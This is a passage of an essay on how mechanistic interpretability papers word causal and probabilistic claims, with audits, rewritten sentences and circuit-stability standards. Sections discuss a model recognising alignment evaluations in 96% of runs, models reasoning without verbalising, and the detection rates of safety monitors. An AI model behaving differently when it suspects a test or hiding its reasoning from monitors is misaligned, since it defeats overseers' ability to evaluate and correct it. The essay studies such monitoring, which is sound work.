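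A finding may still be correct when a paper describes it in stronger terms than its methods support. One of the papers used for calibration did this, yet several groups had replicated its results.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. For example, researchers might replace the activations of a few components, see the answer change and conclude that they have found the circuit. This conclusion assumes that no other components contribute and that the replacement did not activate a route that is normally idle. A large effect can occur even if both assumptions are false. Lin and Liu object to papers that report such an effect as if it made the assumptions unnecessary.

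One coder first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three partly did so. The other two kept the score and the claim separate, and both were studies of how such methods fail.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They also judged that 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, used a validation score in place of assumptions. But the coders had only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally mention a section in the body of a paper, so finding none is weak evidence. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two audits make it likely that strong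 wording is common in the field, but neither gives a reliable rate.

### Whose uncertainty a sentence reports

Both schemes assess how well the evidence supports a claim, but neither covers what a probability in the claim refers to. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for refusal and writes, "There is a 90% probability that the model represents refusal here." This could mean that the probe's output was 0.9 on one prompt, that the probe was right on 90% of a test set, or that the researcher is 90% confident in the finding. If the probe is the only evidence, all three readings get the same method rung on the ladder, and they get the same claim rung because they share the verb "represents."

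*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Hongmin Li, 2026), a paper from outside interpretability, recommends that authors publish each claim together with the stronger claim that their evidence does not support. For a probability, authors could state the most likely misreading: "0.9 is the probe's output on this prompt, not our confidence that the model represents refusal."

Each of the five readings needs its own form of sentence:

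| Reading | Sentence form | What to state with it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's ignorance | "Given these experiments, we are 80% confident that X is the circuit for this task." | The evidence, the rival explanations, and what would make one circuit the only right answer | For X, an experiment that favours a rival; for the 80%, a record of similar claims that hold up much more or less often |
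| Represented uncertainty | "On this input, layer 5 encodes a probability of 0.8 that the machine is in state 1." | The layer and token, the decoding method, and the possible states of the world | Changing the encoded value doesn't affect later predictions as a probability should |
| Open event | "With the weights, prompt and temperature fixed, the next word has a 0.245 chance of being 'rainy'." | Everything held fixed, and when the seed is created | A clearly different share over many fresh seeds, or a seed that already existed |
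| Frequency across inputs | "Removing this edge changed the answer on 70 of 100 prompts drawn from this dataset." | The reference class (here the dataset), how the prompts were chosen, and what counts as a change | A recount or, for a claim about the whole dataset, a new sample with a very different share |
| Conceptual indeterminacy | "The model believes this statement under criterion A but not under criterion B." | Both criteria, and the measurements on which their supporters agree | A measurement that reverses either verdict, or one that both sides accept as decisive |

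If a team writes "we are 80% confident that X is the circuit", a single experiment can show that X is not the circuit, but only a record of many such claims can show that 80% was the wrong degree of confidence. If the team gives 80% to 50 claims and only 25 of them hold up, its confidence is too high. The sentence also needs a criterion for what makes a circuit unique, because if two circuits work equally well, "the circuit" doesn't refer to either one, and the 80% doesn't apply to any definite claim.

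If the seed has not been set and a sentence claims that the model has a 24.5% chance of producing "rainy", 10,000 fresh seeds should produce it about 2,450 times, with a standard deviation of 43. A count of 2,900 would refute the claim. If the user had set the seed in advance, the sentence would need to describe the observer's ignorance of the output instead.

The two verdicts in the last row can both be correct. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction about interpretability itself. People choose their premises, which can vary with the task. Once they have fixed those premises, a model's interpretability is a formal property that they can check.

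### Six published sentences, rewritten

Real sentences often need only a small change. The five examples below include claims from the field both audits examined and from one of the audits. Two are from the circuit study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, one is from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and one is from the index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research. The fifth is from Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which describes the current work of Anthropic's team. N and M stand for numbers the authors would fill in.

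| Source | Original wording | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux, Portet and Peyrard | "the causal effect of a component is a volatile random variable" | For a given prompt and corruption, an edge's effect is fixed. Across our prompts, its standard deviation was often about half its mean. |
| Méloux, Portet and Peyrard | "a posterior distribution over graphs, rather than a single discrete subgraph" | a list of how often our method selected each edge in 100 resamples of the prompts |
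| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | "see which tokens the model is 'considering' mid-computation" | see which tokens score highest if we apply the output layer's weights to an earlier layer |
| Anthropic | "language models can introspect on their internal states" | We call a report introspective if it depends on the internal state that it describes. By this criterion, N of this model's M reports were introspective. |
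| Lindsey | "more of the model's thinking takes place internally without being verbalized" | Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. |
| Lin and Liu | "0/30 papers contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section" | None of the 30 abstracts mentions a section on identification assumptions. |

The survey's sentence is about a method called the logit lens. Researchers take the output weights, W_U, which normally turn the last layer's activations into logits, and apply them to the activations h_ℓ of an earlier layer:

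logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

In one of the survey's examples, a twelve-layer model processes "A B C A B", and the token "C" enters the 20 highest-scoring tokens at layer 6. These scores are exact, and an ordinary run never computes them at layer 6, so the word "considering" misleadingly suggests that the model is undecided between 20 options. According to the survey, the scores show at most what information someone could recover from the activations, and the model may not use that information.

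Lindsey's sentence goes beyond the result given to illustrate it. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning might still write its reasoning out in most ordinary use. Researchers would have to measure separately how often it leaves its reasoning out on ordinary tasks.

The word "can" in Anthropic's sentence also leaves the success rate unspecified, since the sentence would be true after one success or a thousand. The rewording adds a rate and a criterion for introspection. Someone who thinks introspection requires consciousness could reject the criterion and still accept the rate.

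### When 96% is not a degree of suspicion

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure is a frequency across runs, so "the model was 96% sure that it was being tested" would misreport it.

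Suppose a model's outputs mention a possible test in 96 of 100 runs and put its probability at 0.2 each time. If we count the other four runs as zero, the average stated probability is 0.19. Another model's outputs might mention a test in only five runs but state certainty each time. The first model has a much higher rate of mentioning tests, although its stated probability is never above 0.2.

A rate from tests alone also can't show whether a model can tell a test from real use. We would need to know how often it raises the possibility of being tested in ordinary conversations. Its suspicion would carry no information if that rate were also 96%, but would be a good guide if it were 1%. A low rate in tests would be hard to interpret too, because a model might have information about being tested in its activations without writing about it.

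A careful report of how often a model considered that it might be in a test would describe the scenarios, the rule for deciding that the model "considered" this, whether anyone had asked it about tests, and the rate in ordinary use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, asks for explicit guidance on valid and invalid interpretations of results. Here, one sentence would be enough: "This is the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how likely it thought that was."

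### A minimum standard for circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that researchers repeat a circuit search on at least 100 resamples of their prompts and measure the overlap between every pair of resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. They tentatively set the threshold for calling a circuit stable at an average overlap above 0.8, and recommend adding a warning otherwise. Their own resampled circuits averaged 0.561, so most of them would need the warning.

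The threshold is harder to reach for small circuits. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to score 0.8. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 90, the index is 90 / 110, or 0.82. If they have six edges each and share five, it is 5 / 7, or 0.71, so replacing one edge puts them below the threshold. Some of the circuits that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found in Llama had only six or seven edges.

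An average can also hide two different circuits. Suppose half of 100 resamples give one circuit, half give another, and the two circuits overlap by 0.65. About half of all pairs of resamples then have identical circuits, so the average overlap is about 0.82. The result counts as "stable" even though the search has two distinct outcomes. For GPT-2, the researchers sometimes found overlaps that fell into separate clusters. They recommend reporting the variance as well as the average, and how much the circuits' errors vary.

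Even a circuit that passes comfortably may not be the only one that works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes two further scores for this:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part) / (performance of the full network)

sufficiency = (performance with only the part) / (performance of the full network)

In the network with neurons P and Q, each neuron has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Reporting both scores would warn readers against calling either neuron "the circuit".

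The survey recommends comparing both scores with those of random parts of the same size. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds a check in which researchers randomise the network's weights or the data labels. If their explanation fits equally well afterwards, it can't be about what the network learned. The paper also recommends that authors publish their thresholds, datasets, code and exact interventions so others can recompute the results.

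Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what kind of experiment supports it. In the paper, they would then list their assumptions, say how to test each one or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

None of these standards would settle every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that thresholds may have no theoretical basis, and that running all of its tests could take too many resources for large studies. A fixed cutoff can also encourage researchers to adjust their settings until their results pass. Reporting all the overlaps and the settings tried would be more informative than the word "stable".

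### Whether usefulness is enough

Pragmatists could object that much of this care is unnecessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now works directly on safety problems and judges progress by results on test tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. On this approach, if a probe catches dangerous requests, it matters little whether the model "represents" danger or merely has activations that correlate with it.

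Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that a method's success on a test task is evidence about how it will perform in other situations only if that success rules out explanations under which the method would fail in them. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders do worse when the data change. They argue that researchers could predict such failures if they knew which conditions a method's success depended on.

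The pragmatists are right about many everyday claims. "The probe flagged 90% of dangerous requests in this test set and 1% of harmless ones" is useful, and it isn't a claim about what the model represents. The audit by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues offers some support for the pragmatic approach. Applied papers had the lowest average share of claims with a gap, at 0.35, compared with 0.64 for papers on circuit discovery. The researchers say this is because applied papers describe how a system performed, without verbs such as "encodes" and "computes".

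A claim that a probe is useful is a claim about how often it works across inputs, so it needs a reference class. Researchers can often find out whether a probe works on new data by testing it there, without any theory of how the model works. They can't test a lie-detection probe this way on lies that no existing method can identify. Anyone who relies on the probe for those lies is assuming something about what it measures, and should state that assumption.

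### The cost of hedging every sentence

The rewordings above are mostly longer than the originals, and a paper written entirely that way would be tiring to read. Adding "may" to every claim is shorter but doesn't help much, because "the model may encode refusal" could mean that the researchers are unsure, that the model encodes refusal only on some prompts, or that the researchers can't agree on what "encode" means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues gave hedged claims the same rung as unhedged ones because they wanted to measure what a reader skimming the abstract might take away.

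Defining a term once is more efficient. A paper could state, "We write that a layer encodes a concept if a linear probe identifies it in at least 95% of new examples." After that, "layer 6 encodes sentiment" is short and precise. If the abstract uses the term, it also needs the definition, since many readers will read only the abstract.

Writers can qualify preliminary results with one general note instead of qualifying each sentence. In its *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. But anyone who quotes a single finding elsewhere can easily leave the note out. Lin and Liu acknowledge that formal disclosures can also fail, if authors copy the same list of assumptions into every paper. They want reviewers to check whether each assumption comes with a way to find out if it is false.

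Lindsey's update also shows how a laboratory can describe the reliability of its own tools. Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic builds production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

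Stating how reliable a tool is for a particular job is more useful than calling it "promising". Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions. As the only safeguard, it would miss 40%. If a second monitor catches 80% and fails independently of the first, the two together would miss 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If both tended to miss the same actions, they could together miss as many as 20%, no better than the second monitor alone. To judge whether a tool is good enough for its job, readers therefore need its detection rate, its false-alarm rate, the kinds of action in the test, and how often it fails together with the other safeguards.
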